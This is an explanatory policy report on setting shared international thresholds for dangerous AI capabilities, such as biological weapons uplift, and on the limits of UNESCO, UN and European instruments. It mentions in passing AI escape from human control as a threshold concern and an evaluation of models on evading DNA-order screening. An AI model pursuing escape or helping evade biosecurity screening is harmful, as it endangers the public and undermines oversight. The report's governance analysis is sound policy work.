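# Setting shared international thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

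## What a shared capability threshold is and what it takes to set one

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system at which a stated duty or limit takes effect. The duty may be to test further, notify a government, guard the model more closely or hold back its release. Leading developers already set their own thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a published policy that ties stronger controls to what a model can do, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A shared threshold would be one that several states accept and apply to developers on their territory. The hard cases are abilities that bear on national security, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattack and escape from human control.

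In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Before release, it recruits people who have never worked in a laboratory and asks them to carry out part of the procedure for recovering a live virus from its genetic material. Half of them can use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The group with the model succeeds twice as often. The company is based in one country but has customers in a hundred, and someone could misuse the model or an outbreak could begin in any of them. Someone has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold and what should follow: extra safeguards, a warning to other governments, or no release.

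This case is close to a real one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship model a score of about 61% on a test of practical virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

### Four kinds of line

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer, like the company in the invented case, can work out its number before training begins, but that number doesn't measure what the model can do with viruses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats compute as an initial filter for choosing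 which models to examine more closely, and advises against using it to decide on release. Better data and new model designs can also raise ability without more compute, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so next year's smaller model might give the same help while staying below the threshold.

A capability threshold applies to the help the model gives. In this example, the rule might be that if novices with the model complete the procedure at least twice as often as novices with only the internet, the developer must add specified safeguards before release. Researchers call this gain over other available help "uplift". Koessler and colleagues favour capability as the main trigger because it tracks danger better than compute does and is easier to evaluate than danger itself. The thresholds companies use are less precise than this invented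 rule. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes them as largely qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that are too vague to enforce consistently.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation has a numerical one, under which a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's law on frontier models ties "catastrophic risk" to events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which quantifies the severity but not the probability.

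For the invented model, the rule could be that release must not raise the expected number of successful biological attacks by more than a set amount. This rule comes closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to check because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack. As a made-up example, suppose a government tolerates at most 0.01 additional successful attacks a year, and an unaided attempt succeeds with probability 0.0002. If 50 people try each year, the model may add 0.01 ÷ 50 = 0.0002 to each person's chance of success, which doubles it. If 500 people try, the model may add only 0.00002, an increase of a tenth, and a model that doubles each person's chance would exceed the limit tenfold. An estimate of how many people would try could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

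Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. They would first set a tolerable level of risk, then work back through the steps that lead to harm to find the capability that would push risk past that level. They would rely mainly on the capability threshold when making decisions. They regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the tolerable level of risk. A company that must stay under a risk limit has an incentive to underestimate its risk.

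A red line prohibits a use or a behaviour outright. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay from September 2025, distinguishes bans on what people do with AI from bans on what AI systems do. A ban on use would forbid anyone to use the invented model to make a biological weapon, while a ban on behaviour would require the model to refuse every request for such help, even from users who try to trick it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a regulator can test for an ability before a model is released, but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it.

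Banning a behaviour does not remove a model's ability to do it. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while the versions with full production safeguards refused every request. A capability threshold would apply to the score of the version without safeguards, whereas the released product would comply with a behavioural red line for as long as its safeguards hold.

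### Why the same ability is a matter of product safety and of national security

The invented model's ability is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military or harmful purposes. The same skill could help a hospital laboratory grow a virus to test a vaccine or help someone else grow it to spread it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test with 542 biology prompts in three tiers: a narrow set that developers should restrict, a set that should be open to verified researchers, and a set that everyone should benefit from. Whether a model should answer a prompt in the middle tier depends on who is asking, which is rarely clear from the wording.

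Two parts of a government therefore have a stake in the same test result. Officials responsible for product safety want to know whether the company may sell the model. Officials responsible for defence want to know who abroad will get it, whether a rival state already has an equivalent, and perhaps whether their own laboratories should be using it. They may also want the result kept secret, because a precise account of what the model can do would help anyone who wants to use it that way. Companies already deal with both concerns when they police their customers' use of a model for weapons risks. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

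An international agreement is awkward because the same piece of software is both a traded good and a defence asset. States are used to common rules on traded goods but guard their freedom of action in defence.

### The legal forms an agreement can take

Suppose most of the hundred countries agree that twofold uplift should trigger safeguards. What their agreement is worth depends on its form.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A treaty binds the states that have consented to it, often through a formal act called ratification. A state that does not join has no duties under the treaty unless it agrees to them. If an AI developer's home country does not join, the treaty does not restrict the company there, even if ninety-nine other countries ratify it. Those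 countries could still restrict the company's model in their own markets.

A recommendation is a text in which an international organisation urges its members to do something without obliging them to. UN General Assembly resolutions on how states should behave are recommendations. Each of the 193 members has one vote, and the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for recommendations on international peace and security. No member has a legal duty to comply, even if it voted in favour.

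The Security Council can go further, because Article 25 of the Charter obliges every UN member to carry out its decisions, including those without a seat on it. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Not every Council resolution is a binding decision. According to the research service of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, even resolutions under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace, can contain mere recommendations.

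A political declaration records what governments intend and creates no legal duty. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is working on a definition of such texts, and the chair of its drafting committee set out the provisional wording in June 2026. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the key element as being that the written agreement "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The words "as such" leave room for other effects. Some committee members noted that lawyers can still use a non-binding text to interpret a treaty, and it may have binding effects under a participant's domestic law. Governments used a political declaration at Seoul in 2024 when they promised to identify thresholds for severe AI risks.

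The procedure for reaching a decision matters as much as its form. A state can be outvoted in a body that decides by majority, but under a strict consensus rule any participating state can block a decision by objecting. The UN General Assembly uses "consensus" more loosely, to mean adopting a resolution without a vote. It adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions this way, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, and states may go along while holding reservations about parts of the text. If a member ends the consensus by asking for a vote, the Assembly can still adopt the resolution over that member's objection, whereas a body with a strict consensus rule cannot settle the matter by voting.

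Other countries can outvote a developer's home state in the General Assembly, but the result does not bind it. In treaty talks, the home state can block the text if the rules require consensus, and otherwise it can decline to ratify. The Security Council could bind it against its will, unless it is a permanent member with a veto. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, are both permanent members, so any threshold that binds them has to be one they accept or at least decline to veto.

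### Six tests

To set the threshold for the invented model, a body would need to answer all six of these questions. The same questions apply to every body and proposal discussed below.

1. Mandate: do the subjects on which the body may act, under its founding treaty or the resolution that created it, cover this ability in its security aspect as well as its civilian one?
2. Participation: do the states that host frontier developers take part, and would they accept the result?
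3. Measure: have the participants agreed what to measure, by what test, and at what value the line falls?
4. Evidence: can the body find out, from a source that the participants trust, whether a particular model is over the line?
5. Response: when a model is over the line, who must do what, and how soon?
6. Revision: can the body move the line as models and tests change, without negotiating the whole agreement again?

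An agreement has not set a threshold until it names the test as well as the ability, because different tests can give very different results. Two trials examined whether AI models available in mid-2025 help novices with dangerous biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on problems at a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet only. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers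 estimated that AI help made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the threshold were "twofold uplift", the models would be far above it in the computer trial, but the laboratory trial does not show that they exceed it. Neither trial is wrong, since they tested different tasks.

Evidence about a model's capabilities depends on access to the model. To measure what GPT-6.2 Astra could do, SecureBio needed prelaunch access to a version with the biological safeguards removed, which OpenAI never released to the public. It received access on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. An international body would have to obtain the same access from a company through that company's government, or rely on someone who already has it. Some evidence arrives only after release. The Future Society's *Defining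 and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) argues for monitoring incidents because records of real harm can help refine a threshold as well as enforce it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that most existing rules, both company policies and compute rules, set out what a developer must do in response to rising capability but include little about who may then obtain that capability. With users in a hundred countries, this gap is a large part of the problem.

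Revision is urgent because test results go out of date quickly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat logs and notebooks from the laboratory trial. At one step, only 29 of the 77 participants with AI help began lab work with a plan that could have worked, partly because the models had given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a reassuring result from the summer of 2025 was a poor guide by the autumn of 2026. Many treaties take longer than that to enter into force. Amending them is also difficult because, under the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise. A vote to tighten a threshold could therefore leave some states bound by the new threshold and others by the old one.

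## UNESCO and other UN agencies: where their mandates end

UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, has the broadest text on AI of any UN body. In November 2021 its members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which covers subjects from toy robots to policing. That breadth makes UNESCO the first UN agency to check for any existing mandate over dangerous capabilities.

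UNESCO is a specialised agency, an organisation that has its own founding treaty and members, is responsible for one field, and works with the UN under an agreement. The World Health Organization (WHO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) are also specialised agencies.

### What UNESCO may do

Under Article I of the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), UNESCO's purpose is to contribute to peace and security by promoting collaboration among nations through education, science and culture. Peace and security sounds broad enough to cover AI help with biological weapons, but the article ties that purpose to these particular means. The functions it lists are mostly spreading knowledge, supporting education, protecting heritage and helping scholars work together.

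Under Article I of its constitution, UNESCO may recommend agreements that promote the free flow of ideas and conventions that protect books, works of art and monuments. A rule for withholding an AI model because of its ability to explain virology fits neither description, and it is in tension with the first. This doesn't rule out such a treaty, because members have interpreted the mandate broadly before. In 2005 they adopted a convention against doping in sport, which Article I doesn't mention.

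UNESCO's General Conference decides whether to adopt new texts, and each member has one vote. It meets every two years, though a third of the members can demand an extra session. A simple majority of the members present and voting can adopt a recommendation, but a convention, UNESCO's word for a treaty, needs two-thirds of them.

After the vote, each member need only submit the text to its "competent authorities", such as a parliament or a ministry, within a year of the session's close, and later report on what it did. The authorities are free to reject the text. Conventions then go on to ratification, but recommendations do not.

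Members could also amend the mandate to include AI capabilities explicitly. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote, and if it changes the organisation's aims or adds obligations, two-thirds of all members must then accept it separately. In 1995 the General Conference approved a small change to the notice period for leaving UNESCO, but the 2022 edition of the Constitution still lists it as not in force.

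### What the 2021 Recommendation covers

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) covers ethical issues only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate", and members agreed that states should apply it "on a voluntary basis". Governments included security, policing and dual use in its long list of issues, but set no rules for them.

The firmest passages in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence are close to red lines. The Recommendation states that AI systems should not be used for mass surveillance or social scoring, which means rating people on their general conduct. It also states that a human should make the final determination where a decision may involve life and death, and a later paragraph adds that such decisions should not, as a rule, be ceded to AI. Neither passage mentions weapons. A government could argue from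 the scope clause that targeting in war was never covered, and nobody at UNESCO has the power to rule otherwise.

The Recommendation comes closest to a capability threshold in one sentence of its governance chapter. That sentence calls on states, international organisations and other bodies to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". A threshold needs such levels, but the Recommendation leaves others to define them and the tests, and it sets no deadline.

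In December 2022, UNESCO launched two tools for putting the text into practice. The Readiness Assessment Methodology is for assessing a country, including its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, while the Ethical Impact Assessment is for assessing a particular AI system and its likely effects on people. By 2025, more than 60 countries had begun or completed a readiness assessment. India released its own at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

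The United Nations Development Programme does similar work. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments completed since 2024, with ten more under way. These assessments can help a government find out whether it has a competent regulator, but they don't measure whether a model can help a novice recover a virus. The number of countries assessed also doesn't show how many changed their laws.

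### The United States' departure

UNESCO says that 193 states adopted the Recommendation, which passed by acclamation, without a counted vote. The United States was not among them. It had left UNESCO during Donald Trump's first term and returned under Joe Biden after five years away, according to Africanews' *US leaves UNESCO again* (2025).

The United States is about to leave UNESCO for the third time. It gave notice on July 22, 2025. Under Article II of UNESCO's Constitution, a notice takes effect on December 31 of the following year, so US membership ends on December 31, 2026. The State Department told reporters that the country remains a full member until then, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025).

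The American withdrawal from UNESCO changes little about the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which was voluntary anyway, but it will affect anything UNESCO adopts next. From January 2027 the United States will have no vote on a new recommendation and no duty to submit one to its own authorities or report on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so a UNESCO threshold would start without the government best placed to enforce it. China remains a member, and Axios cites experts who expect the American exit to increase China's influence in the UN system.

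A state that has withdrawn from UNESCO can return by depositing a new acceptance of its Constitution, as the United States has done twice. A state that withdraws also remains a party to the UNESCO treaties it has ratified.

### The nuclear weapons question

A UN agency can act only within its field, even when every government takes part. The leading authority on where that field ends is a case about WHO. In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, put a question about nuclear weapons to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. It asked whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used them in war would breach its obligations under international law, including WHO's constitution. In July 1996 the court voted eleven to three not to answer, and it gave its reasons in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

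A request from a specialised agency has to meet three conditions. The agency must have authority to ask the Court for opinions, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. Nobody disputed that WHO had the authority. Some governments argued that the question was political, but the judges held that a question with political aspects is still a legal one if they can answer it by applying law.

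The judges rejected the request because the question fell outside WHO's scope. They went through the 22 functions in WHO's constitution and accepted that it may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures to protect people in case someone uses them. But WHO had asked whether using them was lawful, and its work does not depend on the answer, because radiation does the same harm and survivors need the same care either way.

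WHO's resolution argued that no health service could cope with a nuclear strike, so the only useful response was to prevent one, and that prevention required clarity about the law. The Court replied that WHO could take only preventive steps that fell within its functions. It also cited a 1987 report in which WHO's own management group had said that outlining the political steps to remove the threat was not the group's role.

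The judges then turned to a general rule, the "principle of speciality". Unlike a state, which may act on any subject, an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it, plus any implied powers it needs to do its job. A specialised agency's place in the UN system limits it further. In the Court's view, the use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament fall within the competence of the United Nations itself and "lie outside that of the specialized agencies".

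The judges also rejected two fallback arguments. The first was that the World Health Assembly had adopted its request by the required majority, but following the correct voting procedure could not give WHO a power it lacked. The second was that the UN General Assembly had welcomed the request. The judges took that welcome as political support, not as a ruling on WHO's competence.

On the same day, the Court gave the General Assembly an opinion on a similar question about nuclear weapons. The judges were therefore willing to address the subject when the request came from a body entitled to make it.

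The dissenters thought their colleagues had misread WHO's question. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the opinions, Judge Shahabuddeen took WHO to be asking whether a member would breach WHO's own constitution, which an agency could reasonably want to know. Judge Koroma took the question to be about health effects, well within the remit of an organisation that works mainly on preventive medicine. Judge Weeramantry rejected the idea that UN agencies have strictly separate areas of responsibility. He argued that if WHO may inquire into the legality of a drug that causes cancer, it may also inquire into the legality of a weapon that does. He added that the Court had never turned down an agency's request.

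Judge Oda, who agreed with the majority, noted that WHO's Legal Counsel had repeatedly warned the delegates that the organisation had no competence to make the request.

Weeramantry's comparison is the useful one for AI, because a commercial model is more like the drug than the bomb. It has a manufacturer and civilian users, and an agency that advises on its safety is not regulating armaments. The 1996 opinion therefore leaves UNESCO or WHO some room to recommend safeguards for products that give help with biology, but very little to say whether a defence ministry may build or keep a model above the threshold, or how a state may use one in a conflict.

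Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one dealt directly only with WHO's right to put a question to the Court. Still, a government that disliked a UNESCO draft would probably quote the passage on disarmament. It could also pursue the argument formally, because UNESCO's Constitution refers disputes over its interpretation to the Court or an arbitral tribunal.

### A treaty on military conduct, made under UNESCO

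An obvious objection is that UNESCO already looks after a treaty on how armies fight, the 1954 Hague Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property in the Event of Armed Conflict. The convention forbids attacks on important monuments, museums, archives and similar sites, and forbids armies to use those sites in ways likely to expose them to damage. Governments must write the rules into their military regulations, plan for specialist staff in their armed forces and punish people who break the rules.

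UNESCO could sponsor such a treaty because Article I of its constitution explicitly charges it with protecting the world's monuments and works of art, and empowers it to recommend the necessary conventions. Armies were already familiar with the idea, since the Hague Regulations of 1907 required them to spare buildings devoted to art and religion where possible. The destruction of the Second World War was also recent.

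The states also made the treaty themselves, agreeing on limits for their own forces at a diplomatic conference that UNESCO convened at The Hague. The principle of speciality restricts what an organisation may do, but leaves states free to make promises to one another at a conference that the organisation hosts.

Defence ministries could accept the Convention's terms. It does not limit which weapons a state may own, and an army may set aside the basic protection where military necessity "imperatively requires" it. UNESCO gives technical help and receives periodic reports from governments, but it has no power to inspect an army or punish it. Even on these terms, major military powers were slow to ratify. The United States signed in 1954 and ratified in 2009, and the United Kingdom ratified in 2017.

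UNESCO could use the same method for AI by hosting a conference and letting states agree under their own authority. It would have less to build on, since Article I assigns it no comparable subject and no older rule of war covers models that teach virology. It is also much easier to protect a cathedral by treaty than to limit an AI capability, because both sides can see where the cathedral stands and it will change little in ten years.

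### Military radios and military aircraft

The ITU and ICAO oversee technologies that armed forces use every day, so states wrote an exemption for military use into each agency's founding treaty.

The ITU coordinates the use of radio frequencies so that one country's transmitters don't interfere with another's. Under Article 48 of its Constitution, members keep their "entire freedom" over military radio installations. These installations must still, so far as possible, follow the rules on distress calls, harmful interference and the frequencies to be used. When a military installation provides a service to the public, it must in general follow the ordinary rules for that service.

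Civil aviation has a sharper boundary. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's founding treaty, limits the Convention to civil aircraft and excludes aircraft in military, customs and police service. States promise to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for those state aircraft. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, members approved an additional article in 1984 under which states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It came into force in 1998.

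These carve-outs depend on telling military equipment from civilian equipment, usually by who operates it. That works for a fighter jet but works badly for a frontier model, because a hospital and an army can use the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at the same time. If UNESCO copied the aviation rule, the threshold would apply to a developer's public version but not to the version it supplied to a defence ministry, although both might give the same help with a virus.

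The telecommunications rule is a better model. Under it, armed forces keep their freedom but accept, as far as possible, the few duties that protect everyone else. For AI, the equivalent might be a duty to guard a military model against theft, with no limit on what the model can do.

### A biological threshold in UNESCO's procedure

Suppose a group of members brings UNESCO the rule from the hypothetical case, which requires a developer to add safeguards before release if novices succeed at least twice as often with the model's help.

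The ethics Recommendation took two years from mandate to adoption, which is quick for a text with more than 190 potential objectors. As UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) records, an expert group started work in March 2020, four months after the General Conference asked for a text. The group had a first draft by September, after a consultation that drew more than 50,000 comments. The draft went to governments in March 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021). Government experts then negotiated it online over two weeks, one in April and one in June, as UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) sets out. The next ordinary session of the General Conference falls in late 2027, so the same pace gives these dates:

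| Step | Ethics Recommendation | Biological threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General Conference asks for a draft | November 2019 | November 2027 |
| Expert group starts work | March 2020 | March 2028 |
| First draft | September 2020 | September 2028 |
| Draft goes to governments | March 2021 | March 2029 |
| Government experts negotiate | April and June 2021 | April and June 2029 |
| General Conference adopts the text | November 2021 | November 2029 |
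| Members' deadline for submitting it to their authorities | November 2022 | November 2030 |

The proposal would face the mandate problem from the start. Its sponsors could probably overcome it by presenting the threshold as a matter of research ethics and product safety, and by excluding models that governments build or buy for defence. These are large concessions for a rule about biological weapons, but a majority might accept them.

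The expert group would then need evidence for the number. UNESCO has no laboratory for this and no right to demand a model with its safeguards removed. Its Constitution entitles it to reports from governments, not from companies. Running its own trial would be a large undertaking, and even a trial as large as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues might not settle whether a model gives twofold uplift. The group could borrow evidence from companies, national institutes or the UN's new scientific panel on AI, but those bodies would decide what it saw.

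Government negotiators would receive the draft next, with China present and the United States absent. They would face pressure to replace "at least twice as often", which could embarrass a state's own developers, with a vaguer phrase such as "significant assistance", which probably could not. The 2021 text passed by acclamation partly because it contains no such exact wording.

If the number did survive, the vote would be the easy part, but adoption would turn a requirement for developers into advice to governments about what developers should do. The proposal would therefore fail as a threshold. A government could turn the advice into national law, and a few might, but the United States would not even have to show it to anyone.

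This threshold would take three years from mandate to reach national authorities. By then the test would need replacing, since the laboratory trial was out of date in little more than a year. Any correction would ordinarily have to wait for another General Conference.

A convention would solve part of this. UNESCO's doping convention has an annex of banned substances that follows the World Anti-Doping Agency's list. When the agency changes its list, UNESCO notifies the parties, and the change passes unless two-thirds of them object within 45 days. An AI convention could update its tests the same way, if there were an equivalent agency that governments trusted to write them. Adopting the convention would still take a two-thirds vote, followed by ratification in the countries where the developers are.

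WHO would have a better claim to the subject and a more powerful instrument. Its Assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member that doesn't opt out in time. But Article 21 of WHO's constitution limits these regulations to five subjects, such as quarantine and the safety of biological and pharmaceutical products in international trade, and an AI model doesn't fit easily under any of them. The United States has also left WHO, in January 2026.

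### What UNESCO could usefully do

The first argument for involving UNESCO is its broad membership. Most of its members have no frontier developer, but they have users, laboratories and people who would fall ill in an outbreak. Smaller groups of advanced states exclude most of these members, but at UNESCO they can outvote the countries that build the models and then apply the resulting standard in their own markets. An American company that wants to sell in a hundred countries might find one common standard easier to meet than a hundred different ones.

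UNESCO also has experience getting governments to agree on the wording of a moral limit in science. In 1997 its members adopted a declaration on the human genome under which states should not permit human reproductive cloning, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it the following year. The declaration is not binding, but it gave legislators an agreed text to work from while the science was changing and national views differed.

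For biological uplift, the equivalent contribution would be a standard way to run and report trials. It would define who counts as a novice, what the comparison group may use, which tasks matter and how to publish results without revealing dangerous instructions. The standard would have much to resolve, since the computer and laboratory trials of mid-2025 models produced such different results. It would fall within almost any reading of UNESCO's scientific mandate, and developers could follow it whether or not their governments were members.

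The remaining argument for involving UNESCO is national capacity. A warning that a model has crossed a threshold is of little use to a country with no office to receive it and nobody to assess it. UNESCO already sends people into ministries to ask about laws and skills for its readiness assessments. They could also ask who would receive a warning, whether that person can reach the health and security services, and whether the country has any means of restricting a model.

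Governments may want less from UNESCO than it could offer. At its AI ethics forum in Riyadh in September 2026, the head of Saudi Arabia's AI authority called for common principles, with each country tailoring its policies to its own priorities and culture (杨, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026). A single numerical threshold that triggers the same duty everywhere would leave countries much less room to do this.

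## Defence and national security exemptions in international AI agreements

The treaties on radio and aviation largely exempt armed forces, and governments have taken the same approach to AI. Three sets of rules apply to frontier models, at least on paper: the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the European Union's AI Act, and a series of United Nations resolutions on civilian AI. Their exemptions differ, and the differences determine how much of a developer's business a shared threshold could cover.

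### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the first treaty on AI meant to bind states. The Council has 46 members, is separate from the European Union, and works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-member states joined the talks, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, but China did not.

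Article 3(1) requires governments to apply the Convention in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, including companies under government contract, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). For other private companies, such as a developer selling to the public, a government need only "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so, and voluntary measures can be enough. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway undertook to apply the Convention's principles to private companies directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, cite media reports that the United States, the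 United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to leave out the private sector altogether. The treaty is therefore weak on frontier developers even before any security exemption applies.

Under the second paragraph, a party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. A government may still choose to apply the Convention to its intelligence services. The explanatory report adds that the exemption covers an activity only in so far as it relates to national security. The treaty still applies to a dual-use system's other uses, and to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Each government decides for itself what its security interests are, and the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of states that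 have joined, can only recommend an interpretation.

The third paragraph exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This may be the most damaging exemption for a capability threshold, because a threshold has to apply before release, which is when the company in the hypothetical case runs its virology trial. The explanatory report softens the exemption by stating that a system that later becomes available must in principle comply, including in its design and development. Article 25(2), under which parties exchange information, "as appropriate", on risks that have arisen in research, also still applies. A government that learned of an alarming test result could therefore warn the others, but the wording also lets it decide not to.

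The fourth paragraph excludes national defence without conditions and gives the parties no choice in the matter. The drafters took the wording from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty of 1949, which puts defence outside the work of the whole organisation. A Council of Europe committee therefore had no mandate to write a military threshold, even if every delegate had wanted one. The member states could still agree on one among themselves in another forum.

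These exemptions leave a general duty to manage risk. Article 16 requires parties to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in proportion to the severity and probability of harm. Where appropriate, they must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The article does not specify any capability, test or threshold value. A government that wanted to apply it to biological uplift would probably have to argue from the right to life.

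The Convention is also not in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on May 15, 2026. Stoyanova (2025) notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so the Convention still needs four more ratifications, including at least three by members. China could join only after the Convention enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

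### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is EU law, so countries outside the 27-member bloc cannot sign it, but it applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market. It is also the only one of these instruments with a numerical threshold, 10^25 FLOP of compute. The rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

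Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act contains the security exemption. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces its first two parts in *Article 2*. Under the first, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security. The second exempts AI systems in so far as they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor.

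The exclusion also covers the output of AI systems when that output is used in the EU only for defence or national security purposes, according to the proposal, published by EU Monitor, for the EU to conclude the Council of Europe convention. An intelligence service in Europe may therefore use the answers of a model that runs abroad and has never been sold in the EU.

These exemptions stem from Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". EU legislators therefore could not have claimed authority over it through an ordinary law.

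How far the exemption reaches depends on the word "exclusively". The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the preamble that explains the Act, works through the mixed cases:

- If a developer sells a system for both defence and civilian purposes, the Act applies and the developer must comply. The armed forces may still use the system for defence, and the Act does not govern that use.
- If an army takes up a system sold for civilian purposes, with or without changes, its defence use is outside the Act.
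- If someone uses a military system for civilian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies. Whoever puts it to the new use must make sure that it complies.

The exemption depends on what the system is used for, not who buys it. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, gives the example of recruitment software in a defence ministry. This is a civilian use, so the Act's rules for high-risk employment tools apply in full.

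The second part of Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, which are products built on models, whereas the Act's duties for frontier developers concern general-purpose AI models. The same article's exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release cover "AI systems or AI models". This suggests that legislators did not intend a defence contract to release a developer from its duties for the underlying model, and Modulos reads the Act the same way. The reading is persuasive for a model that is also sold to the public, but less so for one that a government commissions for itself, because the government could rely on the first part of Article 2(3), which protects its powers over national security without mentioning systems or models.

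The boundary of "national security" is also uncertain. In a 2020 case that the campaign group Privacy International brought over British surveillance rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law can apply when a state orders phone and internet companies to give data to its intelligence agencies, even if the purpose is national security. According to an analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, a future ruling could bring the AI Act's exemption into line with this case law. The analysis also notes that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. For example, a police unit that tests a model's knowledge of explosives after a bomb threat might be able to claim either purpose.

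### The United Nations' civilian track

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, without a vote. The United States led the drafting. The resolution covers only AI systems in the "non-military domain", so its recommendations, including the evaluation of risks before release, do not apply to military AI.

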